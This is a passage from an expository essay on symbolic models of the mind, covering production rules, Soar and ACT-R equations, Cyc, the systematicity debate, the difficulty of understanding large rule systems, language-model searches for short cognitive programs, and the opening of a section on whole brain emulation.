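- If the sum of a column is nine or less, write it down and move to the next column.
- If the sum of a column is more than nine, write its last digit, add a 1 to the next column and move there.

The list doesn't set the order in which the rules act. The second and third can apply only after a sum arrives, and the contents of working memory determine which one does. If we delete the instruction to add a 1, the model writes 2 in the units column and 3 in the tens column, giving 32, a mistake that children also make.

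A production rule for addition is a theory of one skill. Newell came to think psychology had too many such separate theories and needed a single set of mechanisms for all of them. A cognitive architecture is an attempt to provide that set. It specifies the memory systems, how rules compete and how learning works, while the modeller supplies the rules and facts for each task. Keeping the mechanisms the same across tasks makes it harder to get a good result by inventing a new one for every experiment.

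### Soar and ACT-R

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) compares the two best-known architectures. Soar, which Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, is mainly for building capable AI agents. ACT-R, from the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, is mainly for modelling human behaviour. Both have a working memory, a long-term memory for facts and another for skills, and both work by performing one small deliberate act after another. In models of people, each act takes about 50 milliseconds.

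ACT-R fires one rule per cycle. Its working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small bundle of information called a chunk. If several rules match the buffers, ACT-R usually chooses the one with the highest utility. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, 2004) defines utility as *U* = *PG* − *C*, where *P* is the estimated chance that the rule will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal and *C* is the expected cost, usually in time.

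Suppose a child can recall a sum, with an 80% chance of success at a cost of 1, or count on her fingers, with a 95% chance at a cost of 4. If the goal is worth 10, recalling has a utility of 7 and counting has 5.5, so she should recall. If it is worth 40, perhaps in an exam, recalling has a utility of 31 and counting has 34, so she should count. The model adds random noise to the utilities, so it won't always make the same choice.

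Soar divides the same act into smaller parts. Some rules propose *operators*, which are actions the system might take. Others compare the proposals, and others carry out the chosen one. Many rules can act at once, but Soar selects only one operator at a time, so it can get stuck if no rule proposes an operator, if it has no reason to prefer one of several, or if it doesn't know how to carry out the one it chose.

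Soar treats getting stuck, known as an *impasse*, as a new problem to solve. If the child's model has no rule for choosing between recalling and counting, Soar opens a *substate*, a temporary workspace for evaluating the choice, for instance by simulating the result of each method. Once it reaches a decision, it closes the substate and stores a new rule that goes straight from the original situation to the decision. This process, called *chunking*, saves Soar from working through the same impasse again.

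ACT-R learns new rules by merging two that often act one after the other. A merged rule starts with low utility, so ACT-R must relearn it many times before it replaces the original pair. Soar can use a new rule immediately, which is convenient in a robot but faster than people learn. Laird reports that his group had to change Soar to require repetition too when they tried to closely match how people learn procedures.

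### ACT-R's memory equations

ACT-R is a symbolic model, but numbers decide which symbols it can reach. Each fact in long-term memory has a base-level activation, *B*, which depends on how often and how recently the system has used it:

*B* = ln(*t*₁^−*d* + *t*₂^−*d* + … )

Each *t* is the time since one past use of the fact, and *d* sets how quickly the effect of a use fades. Modellers normally set *d* to 0.5. If nothing else in the current context affects the fact, the time needed to retrieve it is

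retrieval time = *F*e^−*B*

where *F* is a scaling factor that modellers estimate for each task. Raising e to the power −*B* undoes the logarithm, so the retrieval time is just *F* divided by the sum in the first equation.

Suppose a fact was used 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, and *F* is set to 1 second to keep the arithmetic simple. The more recent use contributes 10^−0.5, or about 0.316, and the older one contributes 100^−0.5, or 0.1. The sum is 0.416, so the retrieval time is 1 divided by 0.416, or about 2.4 seconds. Another use 1,000 seconds ago would add only 0.032, raising the sum to 0.448 and cutting the retrieval time to about 2.2 seconds. Old practice still helps, but each old use contributes much less than a recent one.

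Anderson and Lael Schooler chose this formula by asking what a good memory should do. They studied how well the number of times something had come up, and how recently, predicted whether people would need it again, and the formula tracks those odds. It is therefore justified at Marr's computational level, which concerns what memory is for, and is also part of a model of the steps people go through.

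Retrieval also depends on context. Seeing the word "hippie" makes facts about hippies easier to retrieve, but the more of these facts you know, the less the word helps with each one. In an experiment that Anderson describes, people spent ten days practising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. With the settings from that study, ACT-R predicts that retrieval should take about twice as long when the person and the place each have three associations as when each has only one. Predicted and observed recognition times correlated at 0.986. However, Fisher, Fegley and colleagues point out in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R* that laboratory support for this part of the theory covers only about one to four associations per item, whereas most of us know hundreds of facts about a close friend.

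### An experiment on practice and forgetting

The activation equation makes a stronger prediction about practice and delay, because it uses one formula for both. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, tested it by having students learn eight made-up facts about the times of two sessions of a sport. One fact was that skydiving took place at 5 p.m. one Saturday and at 4 p.m. the following Monday. Each fact was an example of a hidden rule, here that the second session is two days later and an hour earlier in the day. The experimenters then told the students that the facts were examples of rules, gave them one time from a new pair, and asked them to work out the other.

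Everyone had four days of practice, with 40 rounds of all eight rules on each day, but the gaps between the days varied. One group waited a week after the first day, another waited a week after the third, and the last waited a month after the third. Of the 30 students who signed up, 25 finished.

The students took about 35 seconds per problem at the start and about 7 at the end. They usually began each new day slower than they had ended the last one, especially after a month away, but soon caught up. The equation explains this because recent uses add a lot to the sum but fade quickly, so a break removes most of their effect and a few new rounds restore it. The model accounted for 97.4% of the variation in the average times, with a fitted *d* of 0.52, close to the usual 0.5.

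That fit is impressive, but it required an adjustment to how time was measured. With clock time, the equation would predict much more forgetting overnight than there was. The experimenters instead measured time in rounds of practice and estimated from the data that a day away was equivalent to about seven rounds, far fewer than the 40 in a single session. They suggest that forgetting may depend on the number of interfering events rather than on hours, but the equation itself did not predict this. The model also underestimated how much students slowed down after the first break. It predicted an average of 1.8 seconds, and the observed average was 3.1.

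About a year later, Anderson and colleagues brought back 11 people who had done a simpler version of the experiment. The model still accounted for 89.7% of the variation, but with a *d* of 0.38 and a day equivalent to 74 rounds. Other combinations of these values fitted almost as well, so experiments of this kind can't settle the exact rate of forgetting. ACT-R's published definition is also unclear. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) notes that even the decay rate differs between sources without explanation.

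The experiment is good evidence that one simple formula captures much of how practice and forgetting combine. But a theory with quite different rules, or none, could use the same formula, so the experiment is not evidence for production rules.

### Everyday common sense

Logic puzzles and memory tasks suit symbols because the experimenter has already decided which facts are relevant. Ordinary life is the hardest test of whether symbols are sufficient, because nobody has picked out the relevant facts in advance.

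In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that could answer questions about short stories set in restaurants. The programs used a *script*, a stored outline of what normally happens, in which people sit down, order, eat and pay. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who later wrote the history of the symbol–neuron dispute with his brother Stuart, criticised this approach, asking whether such a program could say if the waitress walked forwards or backwards to the table, or if the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Anyone who has been to a restaurant can answer these questions, but nobody would think to put the answers in a script.

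Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that adding more facts to a symbolic program would never be enough to give it common sense. A program with a million facts has to find the few that matter in its current situation. If it uses rules for that, it needs further rules for deciding when those rules apply, because every rule has exceptions that depend on the situation. He thought people escape this regress because their common sense consists mostly of skills and a practical feel for situations, rather than knowledge they could state. If he was right, symbols aren't necessary for human intelligence, and making them sufficient would be very hard.

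The most sustained attempt to prove him wrong was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat wanted to write down the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, for example that people stop buying things when they die, or that you can't be in two cities at once. His staff entered these facts and rules by hand in a formal language based on logic, so a program could draw conclusions from them.

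Cyc's developers soon found that common-sense statements can contradict each other. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. They therefore divided Cyc's knowledge into *microtheories*. Each microtheory only has to be internally consistent, so one can cover the real world and another Bram Stoker's novel. Searching through so many rules by general logical methods was also much too slow, so the team added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules to speed up common kinds of inference.

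In 1986 Lenat and his colleagues estimated that Cyc would need around 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. They hoped it would then contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading. Yuxi Liu's history *Cyc* (2025) puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc never became able to learn on its own.

Cyc helped medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic turn English questions about groups of patients into precise database searches. It could also make everyday inferences of the kind Lenat wanted. When Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited in 1994, he saw it respond to a request for "someone relaxing" with a photograph of men holding surfboards. It found the photograph by reasoning from a written description. But it could not handle many of the ordinary questions Pratt had brought.

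Cyc is strong evidence that writing common sense down by hand is not a practical way to build a general intelligence. The original estimate of how many assertions it would need was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, and the system did not become able to learn for itself when it passed that target. Its makers also ran into the problem Dreyfus had described, of finding what is relevant in a huge store of knowledge, and had to keep building new machinery to deal with it. This doesn't strictly refute the claim that symbols are sufficient, because someone could still say that Cyc needed another 30 million assertions. It also doesn't vindicate everything Dreyfus believed, because language models can easily say which way the waitress walked, and they learned to do it without a body or any experience of restaurants.

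### Do neural networks merely implement symbols?

Symbolic researchers had a different reply available to anyone who thought neural networks were an alternative. Even if the brain is a network, it might be a network that runs a symbolic program, just as the EL-8's transistors do decimal arithmetic. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist, made the best-known case for this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It can be set out in four steps:

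1. Human thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, which keep their meaning when they are rearranged, and that the mind's processes respond to how the parts are arranged. This is what a symbolic model provides.
3. A network made only of units that excite or inhibit one another doesn't guarantee this. It could have a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".
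4. So either a network has no such structure, in which case it can't explain systematic thought, or it has the structure, in which case it is just a way of building a symbolic mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism might explain how the brain implements thinking but not what thinking is. They objected that although networks could be systematic, they could just as easily not be.

Paul Smolensky replied that there was a third possibility, in which a network represents the parts of a thought and how they are arranged without storing them as separate symbols. In his method, each person and each role is a list of numbers. For example, John could be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). The network puts a person in a role by multiplying each of the person's numbers by each of the role's. John as lover is then (1, 0, 0, 0),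 and Mary as loved one is (0, 0, 0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for "John loves Mary". The same procedure gives (0, 1, 1, 0) for "Mary loves John".

The two thoughts have different codes, and another simple multiplication recovers who is in which role. With longer and less tidy lists, every unit helps represent every person and role, so no separate part of the network holds the symbol for John. Smolensky thought that symbolic rules describe such a network the way Newton's laws describe the motion of a ball. Both are accurate enough for most purposes, but the exact account is at a lower level.

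Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a thought can cause something only if they are present, as the word "John" is present in a written sentence. Smolensky's network contains only the combined numbers. They added that networks don't have to use his method. This second point is correct, but it applies to symbolic models too. A programmer could easily write a production system with a rule for "John loves Mary" and no rule for "Mary loves John". Symbols make systematic thought convenient but don't guarantee it, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument favours symbolic models less than they thought. The point about causes is also weak, since the combined numbers do cause the right answers and the network can recover each part when needed.

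Researchers can test whether networks learn to be systematic. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate simple commands, such as "walk twice", into actions. They taught the networks the word "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of other verbs, and then tested them on new commands such as "jump twice". A child could do this, but the networks got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right.

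That seemed to support Fodor and Pylyshyn, but later models did better. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on many tiny invented languages. The meanings of the words kept changing, so the network had to learn how to combine words that were new to it. It then did about as well as people on a new language, with a little over 80% correct, and made some of the same mistakes. It still failed when the right answer was longer than any in its training. A large language model had already overcome that limit in 2022, when Denny Zhou and colleagues gave it 14 examples and had it break each command into simpler ones. It solved at least 99% of the commands, including the long ones, while the same model solved only about 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

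These results show that a network can behave systematically without anyone building symbols into it. But test scores can't show whether such a network has learned to do something symbolic internally, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect.

### Cognitive architectures in 2025 and 2026

Rosenbloom, who helped create Soar, no longer accepts the physical symbol system hypothesis as Newell and Simon stated it. In *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023), he writes that work on neural networks and cognitive architectures has weakened the hypothesis, but that nobody has found a satisfactory replacement. He proposes a hybrid that gives up the sharp division between symbolic and neural systems.

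Soar and ACT-R are still used in research, but they don't compete with language models as general-purpose AI. Some researchers now use language models for work that used to limit these architectures. *NL2GenSym* (2025), for example, uses language models to write Soar's production rules from descriptions in ordinary English. A person no longer has to write every rule by hand, which took the most effort in Cyc, and Soar still runs the rules as usual.

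Ideas from the architectures also appear in *language agents*, which are language models inside a program that gives them memory, tools and a way to keep track of a task. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with 42 recent systems and eight families of software for running agents. It reports that agents already have versions of many of the older mechanisms, including adaptive memory and recovery from failure. In many cases there is no sign that the designers borrowed these mechanisms, and they arrived at similar solutions because they faced the same problems.

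The resemblance is often shallow. An agent's "memory" may be just a searchable store of text, whereas in ACT-R the history of each fact determines whether the system can retrieve it, how long that takes and which competing facts interfere. Fan and Lan list five combinations of mechanisms that they could not find in any of the recent systems. One is ACT-R's link between the activation of memories, the time needed to retrieve them and the choice of action. Another is Soar's full response to an impasse, in which the system identifies the kind of failure, works on it in a separate space and turns the solution into a new rule. Their classification is provisional because no second person has independently checked it yet, and they do not claim that adding these mechanisms would improve an agent's performance.

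## Can the builders of symbolic models understand them?

Without its instruction to carry, the production-rule model of column addition gives 32 for 27 + 15, but its builder can find the fault in minutes. She lists the rules in the order they fired, finds the one that dealt with 7 + 5, sees that it never adds a 1 to the next column, and puts the instruction back. She can also say, without running the model, that it failed on every sum that needed a carry and no others.

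That is builder's understanding at its best, and it is the main attraction of symbolic models for people who want to explain the mind. The builder must be able to read each rule, trace which rules fired, and change one rule without changing the others, which is easy with three rules.

### Rules that are right separately and wrong together

Suppose the builder adds a shortcut so that when one of the digits in a column is 0, the model writes down the other digit and moves to the next column. This works for 105 + 92. But for 105 + 97 the model can now give 192 instead of 202. The units add up to 12, so the model writes 2 and adds a 1 to the tens column, which then contains 0, 9 and the carried 1. If the shortcut fires there, the model writes 9 and ignores the carried 1. Someone checking the shortcut or the carrying rule alone could easily find nothing wrong. To avoid the mistake, the builder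 had to consider carrying when she wrote the shortcut.

A program with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of rules that might interfere like this. With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs, and with 10,000 rules there are 49,995,000. In most pairs the two rules have nothing to do with each other, but the builder has to know which pairs are exceptions, and some faults involve three or more rules.

The best-known example of a rule-based program outgrowing its builders' understanding is XCON, originally called R1. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to turn a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a full specification. He gave it facts about each component, such as its voltage, and production rules for fitting the components together. DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to Middlesex University's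 *Configuration with R1/XCon*. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

Early versions of XCON had several hundred rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year. That many rules form about 19 million pairs. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

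XCON was a commercial tool, not a model of the mind, and DEC had to make many of the revisions because its products kept changing. The fixed machinery of a cognitive architecture should need fewer revisions. But XCON used the same kind of if-then rules as Soar and ACT-R, and it kept working well while its builders found it harder to change. The fact that a program works well is therefore poor evidence that anyone still understands it.

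### Minsky's courts and Weizenbaum's warning

Twenty years earlier, Minsky (1967) had described in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* how programmers lose track of their own programs. He did this to refute the idea that a computer can do something only if the programmer knows exactly what to do and how.

Minsky compared parts of a large program to courts of law. One of his examples was Bertram Raphael's question-answering program, in which a subprogram determined whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part" by checking what the program had already stored about the things in the sentence. Its interpretation of "Dick has a chain" could therefore depend on whether someone had already typed "John owns a chain". If a program contains many such courts, and each can call on the others, even the person who wrote all the principles may have little idea when each will act.

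Patches make a program even harder to understand. Warren Teitelman wrote a program to solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, but it kept making moves that got the missionaries eaten. He typed in advice that made the part of the program measuring progress reject dangerous moves. Such advice is convenient because a programmer can add it without knowing much about how the program works. If something goes wrong later, the next programmer can study the whole program and fix it properly, or guess at the cause and add more advice. Minsky wrote that after enough guesses, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". He expected several people to patch the same program independently, so none of them would understand all of it.

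Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, found this prospect alarming. He had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he gave a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs". He observed that teams build large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers have left by the time other people depend on the result. Their successors are afraid to change much in case they break something they can't repair, so the system can only grow.

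Weizenbaum made an exception for programs based on a theory, because builders can use the theory to work out what the program should do in a case nobody has tried. He thought most large programs were instead collections of rules of thumb that worked in the cases their programmers had foreseen, and he included both ELIZA and the General Problem Solver. This is the most useful part of his argument, because it explains how two programs of the same length can differ in how well their builders understand them. His claim that such systems can only grow was too strong, since DEC managed, at considerable expense, to revise half of XCON every year and then started over.

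### What a trace leaves out

*What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, illustrates Weizenbaum's point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a complete record of its calculations would be far too long for anyone to read.

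Even a short trace can omit what the builder most needs to know. MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics and could display the rule behind any question it asked. William Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students, and explained in 1983 why they were not enough. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight, but the rules omitted the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. Without that reason, a doctor can't tell when to break the rule, such as when the alternative to stained teeth is a fatal infection.

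Another rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism. This spared doctors a needless question about small children, but the rule listed age as if it were another piece of medical evidence. The builder can read such a rule and still not know which parts are safe to change.

### Misleading names

Rules are readable partly because programmers choose familiar words for them. Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) attacked this habit in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". According to Ireson-Paine, the paper ridiculed three mistakes that were damaging AI's credibility, and McDermott admitted to making them himself.

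One of the mistakes McDermott described was what he called "wishful mnemonics". Researchers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND have assumed what they were supposed to prove, and may fool themselves more than anyone. McDermott recommended calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether anyone still believed it understood something (the passage is reproduced in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). *Truly Part of You* discusses another of his examples, a program that represents a fact about happiness by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second label G1073, the program contains only the information that HAPPINESS is a G1073. McDermott also thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused needless excitement, and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

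Some symbolic models pass this test. If we replace "column", "sum" and "carry" with arbitrary codes, the addition model still gives 42 for 27 + 15, and a patient reader could work out that it is adding by following what happens to the digits. The names save the reader time but add nothing to the rules, whereas in the happiness example nearly all the meaning comes from the reader's knowledge of English. The danger increases with the size of the model, because a builder with thousands of rules can't keep tracing them all and has to trust the names.

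### A good fit to the wrong theory

A builder may understand her model completely and still be wrong about the mind. In 1978 John Anderson, who later developed ACT-R, showed that theories with different mental representations can predict the same behaviour. Psychologists were then arguing about mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found that people take steadily longer to decide whether two drawings show the same object as the angle between them increases, as if people were turning a picture in their heads. Other psychologists thought the mind stored only sentence-like descriptions.

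Anderson's argument applies whenever we can translate one representation into another and back without losing information. Suppose one theory is that people store a picture and rotate it. A rival theory could be that they store a description, and that each mental step translates the description into the picture's form, performs the rotation and translates the result back. Both theories predict the same answers, just as decimal and binary calculators agree on every total. The two theories also predict the same reaction times if the rival's steps take the right amount of time.

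Critics, including Zenon Pylyshyn, objected that the rival explains less because someone has to tailor it to copy the original. That is a good reason to prefer the original, but it is separate from the fit to behaviour. Anderson accepted that simplicity and evidence from the brain could help decide between theories.

The problem also arises when nobody sets out to build a rival. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which people work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, they gave a language model a correct program and a person's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines of the program so that it produced that answer. They then ran each altered program to check. The altered programs reproduced 49% of the wrong attempts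 they analysed, and the median error had two different programs that produced it.

To test the method, they also created 148 errors themselves, so they knew which program had produced each one. When the language model could change up to three lines, it found a program that reproduced the error for all but one of them. But it recovered the original program only about two-thirds of the time. In one puzzle, for example, a square's central cell keeps its old colour when it should change. A program can produce this mistake by recolouring only the background cells, or by leaving out the step that fills the centre.

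*Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) suggests using brain recordings to choose between programs that predict the same behaviour. Many of these programs contain hidden quantities, such as how valuable an option seems at a given moment, and researchers can look for brain activity that changes with them. If this works, people modelling the mind's procedures will need some of the evidence that researchers copying the brain collect.

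A theory can also fit the data well because it could have fitted almost anything. We can draw a straight line through any two points because its slope and height are both adjustable, so the fit is no evidence that the next point will be on the line. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in "How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?" (2000) that psychologists often presented roughly this kind of evidence. They said a good fit should persuade us only if we know what results the theory rules out, how uncertain the data are, and whether other plausible results would have counted against the theory.

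Language models can now generate hundreds of candidate theories, which makes this question more urgent. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model write programs to predict people's choices in a planning task, using data from 548 people. They scored the programs by a measure that penalises bad predictions and extra adjustable numbers, so lower is better. With automatic checks for invalid logic and redundant numbers, the final programs averaged 221. Without the checks, they averaged 158, but scores varied enormously between runs. About 18% of the programs accepted during the unchecked searches could give different predictions from the same data, and 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict. Testing on new people wouldn't expose the second fault, because the program would use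 their choices too.

### Bonini's paradox

*Bonini's paradox* is named after Charles Bonini, who simulated the decisions of a business firm in the early 1960s. The paradox is that the more complete a model becomes, the harder it is to understand, until it is as puzzling as the thing it represents. The addition model is clear because it leaves out boredom, distraction and the child's other plans. Including them might improve its predictions, but each would add more rules and more ways for rules to interact, and a model of everything a child does might need as much study as the child.

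The paradox is less severe for a program than it sounds, because a builder can stop the program, delete a rule and run it again from exactly the same point, which nobody can do with a child. But XCON's builders could do this too, and they still found XCON harder to change as it grew.

Modular design offers more help. Suppose a builder divides 10,000 rules into 100 modules of 100 rules, and lets the modules affect one another only through agreed inputs and outputs. There are 4,950 pairs of rules in each module, or 495,000 in all, plus 4,950 pairs of modules. This leaves about 500,000 possible interactions instead of 50 million. Cyc's microtheories were a step in this direction. But not all thinking divides up so neatly. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception may be modular but general reasoning isn't, because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any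 other. For example, news of a train strike may change what you cook for dinner if it means your vegetarian friend can't come.

A fixed architecture is a better answer to Roberts and Pashler. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists language learning and the training of helicopter pilots among the areas that modellers study with architectures. If the same memory equation, with the same rate of forgetting, has to work in both, failure in either counts against it. But a convenient set of rules for one task can still hide a fault in the architecture.

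The remaining option is to keep the model small and accept that it will leave a great deal out. Until recently, this also meant worse predictions than a neural network could make.

### Letting AI search for short programs

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for better symbolic models of how people, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards. In the experiments, the subject repeatedly chooses between a few options and learns which ones bring rewards. The language model writes a short program to predict the next choice. A computer adjusts the program's numbers to suit each subject and measures how well it predicts choices not used in the fitting. The language model then modifies the more successful programs, and the cycle repeats. For all three species, the resulting programs predicted choices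 better than the best models scientists had written by hand. However, in *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, an early report on the rats, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a simple neural network still predicted choices significantly better than the programs did.

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, largely closed that gap. They used five datasets, one each from humans, monkeys and flies and two from rats, and held out half of the subjects for testing. They measured fit by the average probability that a program gave to the choice the subject actually made. The best programs beat the hand-written models by 5.8 percentage points for humans, and by between about 0.5 and 1.4 points for the other four datasets. Overall,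 the programs did about as well as neural networks, with a better fit on three datasets and a worse fit on the human one.

These programs were long and repetitive, and on average about 13 times as complex as the hand-written models. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity by *Halstead effort*, a rough estimate of the work a programmer would need to do to understand a piece of code. It depends on how many operators (such as + and =) and operands (names and numbers) the code contains, and how many of them are different:

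effort = *N* log₂ *n* × (*a*/2) × (*B*/*b*)

Here *N* is the total number of operators and operands, *n* is the number of different ones, *a* is the number of different operators, *B* is the total number of operands and *b* is the number of different operands. For the line "x = x + y", *N* is 5, *n* is 4, *a* is 2, *B* is 3 and *b* is 2, so the effort is 10 × 1 × 1.5, or 15. Renaming x to "learning rate" leaves the effort at 15, so the measure doesn't reflect whether names are helpful or misleading.

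The researchers then had the language model simplify the programs while keeping a set share of their advantage over the hand-written models. The results are the nearest thing we have to a measurement of Bonini's paradox:

| Share of the advantage kept | Complexity, compared with the best-fitting programs | Could the researchers understand them? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 30% | Often not fully |
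| At least 75% | 14% | Yes, with moderate effort |
| At least 50% | 10% | Yes, readily |

The simplest programs were about 59% as complex as the hand-written models, and nearly all of the discovered programs predicted significantly better than those models. The researchers judged the programs' readability themselves, but their judgment is believable because they also worked out new predictions from the programs and checked them.

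In the human task, people press one of four keys and receive between 1 and 100 points. On first reading, the programs seemed to use the standard learning rule, which moves a key's value a little towards each new reward. The researchers then automatically deleted or altered one operation at a time and measured the effect on fit. They found they could replace this rule with a simpler one that sets the key's value to the latest reward. The values of the other keys drift towards the recent average reward. This predicts that a high reward on the last turn makes people repeat their choice, while high rewards before that encourage them to switch. The standard rule predicts that the earlier rewards should encourage repetition too. The unexpected pattern was present in the data, which other researchers had already collected.

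The builders at first inferred the wrong mechanism from the familiar-looking code, a mistake McDermott warned that familiar names could cause. They discovered the error by changing the program instead of trusting their reading of it. This check is practical only if the program is short. It also doesn't establish that people's brains use the rule. Kasenberg and colleagues say there is no guarantee that they do, and treat the programs as hypotheses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) does the same with programs that predict moves in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and analyses the simplest programs that fit well rather than the best-fitting ones.

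The programs are also readable partly because the tasks are narrow, with no more than four options to choose from. For each dataset, Kasenberg and colleagues combined the most useful mechanisms into a single program by hand and confirmed that they still worked together. The search had found quite different mechanisms for the five datasets, and the researchers did not try to combine them all into one program. A model of a whole mind would need many such mechanisms and a way to select which to use when, so its builders would again have to work out how the parts interact.

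## How a brain-level copy is made, and how far the work has come

In May 2007, researchers met in Oxford to discuss what it would take to copy a human brain onto a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Their plan was to scan the structure of one particular brain and build a software model so faithful that it would behave essentially the same way as the original. The builders would need a full list of the brain's parts and the rules for how those parts affect one another from moment to moment, but they wouldn't need a theory of how the whole brain thinks.

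Nobody has yet made such a copy of any animal's brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom called emulation "only a theoretical technology" and wanted anyone who proposed a design to list its untested assumptions, along with experiments that could test them. In their roadmap, researchers would scan the tissue, interpret the images, simulate the neurons as well as the body and its surroundings, and then check the result.

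Sandberg and Bostrom also had to decide how to define success, because no copy could match its original for ever. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the two systems behave quite differently. They therefore asked only that the copy stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original.

### Choosing the level of detail

People who build a copy of a brain first decide which details to leave out. An emulator of an old computer reproduces its memory and its processor's instructions but not the currents in its chips, because programs will run without them. For a brain, the right level of detail is still unknown. A modeller can treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, or divide it into hundreds of compartments, each with its own ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane).

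Computing power limits this choice less than one might expect. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that a simple model neuron needs between 1 and 100 kilobytes of memory and one to ten million operations a second. At that level of detail, a gaming computer can run a fruit fly's brain. A mouse's would need about 20 graphics processors and a human's about 20,000, which would spend most of their time moving data.

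But every extra detail needs a value that somebody has to measure. A simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers, and a detailed one can have millions. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better emulations is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes records one neuron as several or two as one, so people have to check the results. The map can be written as a table of the number of synapses from each neuron to every other.

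The first map, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, took 15 years. The team's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the work, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent projects on small animals. Proofreading accounts for much of the difference. In an early trial on the fly brain, reconstructing a neuron took an average of 11 hours of human work. A few years later, checking one took about 20 minutes.

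Electron microscopes produce grey images that reveal little about a cell's chemistry. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies and expands it up to twenty times. An ordinary light microscope can then show synapses, and fluorescent dyes can mark the proteins that determine how each one works. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, also gives each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, so software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell.

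### From a map to firing neurons

A wiring map is static, so the modeller has to add equations to simulate the neurons' activity. The usual choice is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* model. Input raises the voltage across a neuron's membrane, while charge leaks out and pulls the voltage back towards its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage drops back to rest.

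Let *v* be the voltage above rest. The drive, *I*, is the level at which *v* would eventually settle if the neuron never fired, and the time constant, *τ*, sets how quickly it gets there:

d*v*/d*t* = (*I* − *v*)/*τ*

If the drive is steady and the threshold is *θ*, a neuron starting from rest will fire after

time to fire = *τ* ln(*I*/(*I* − *θ*))

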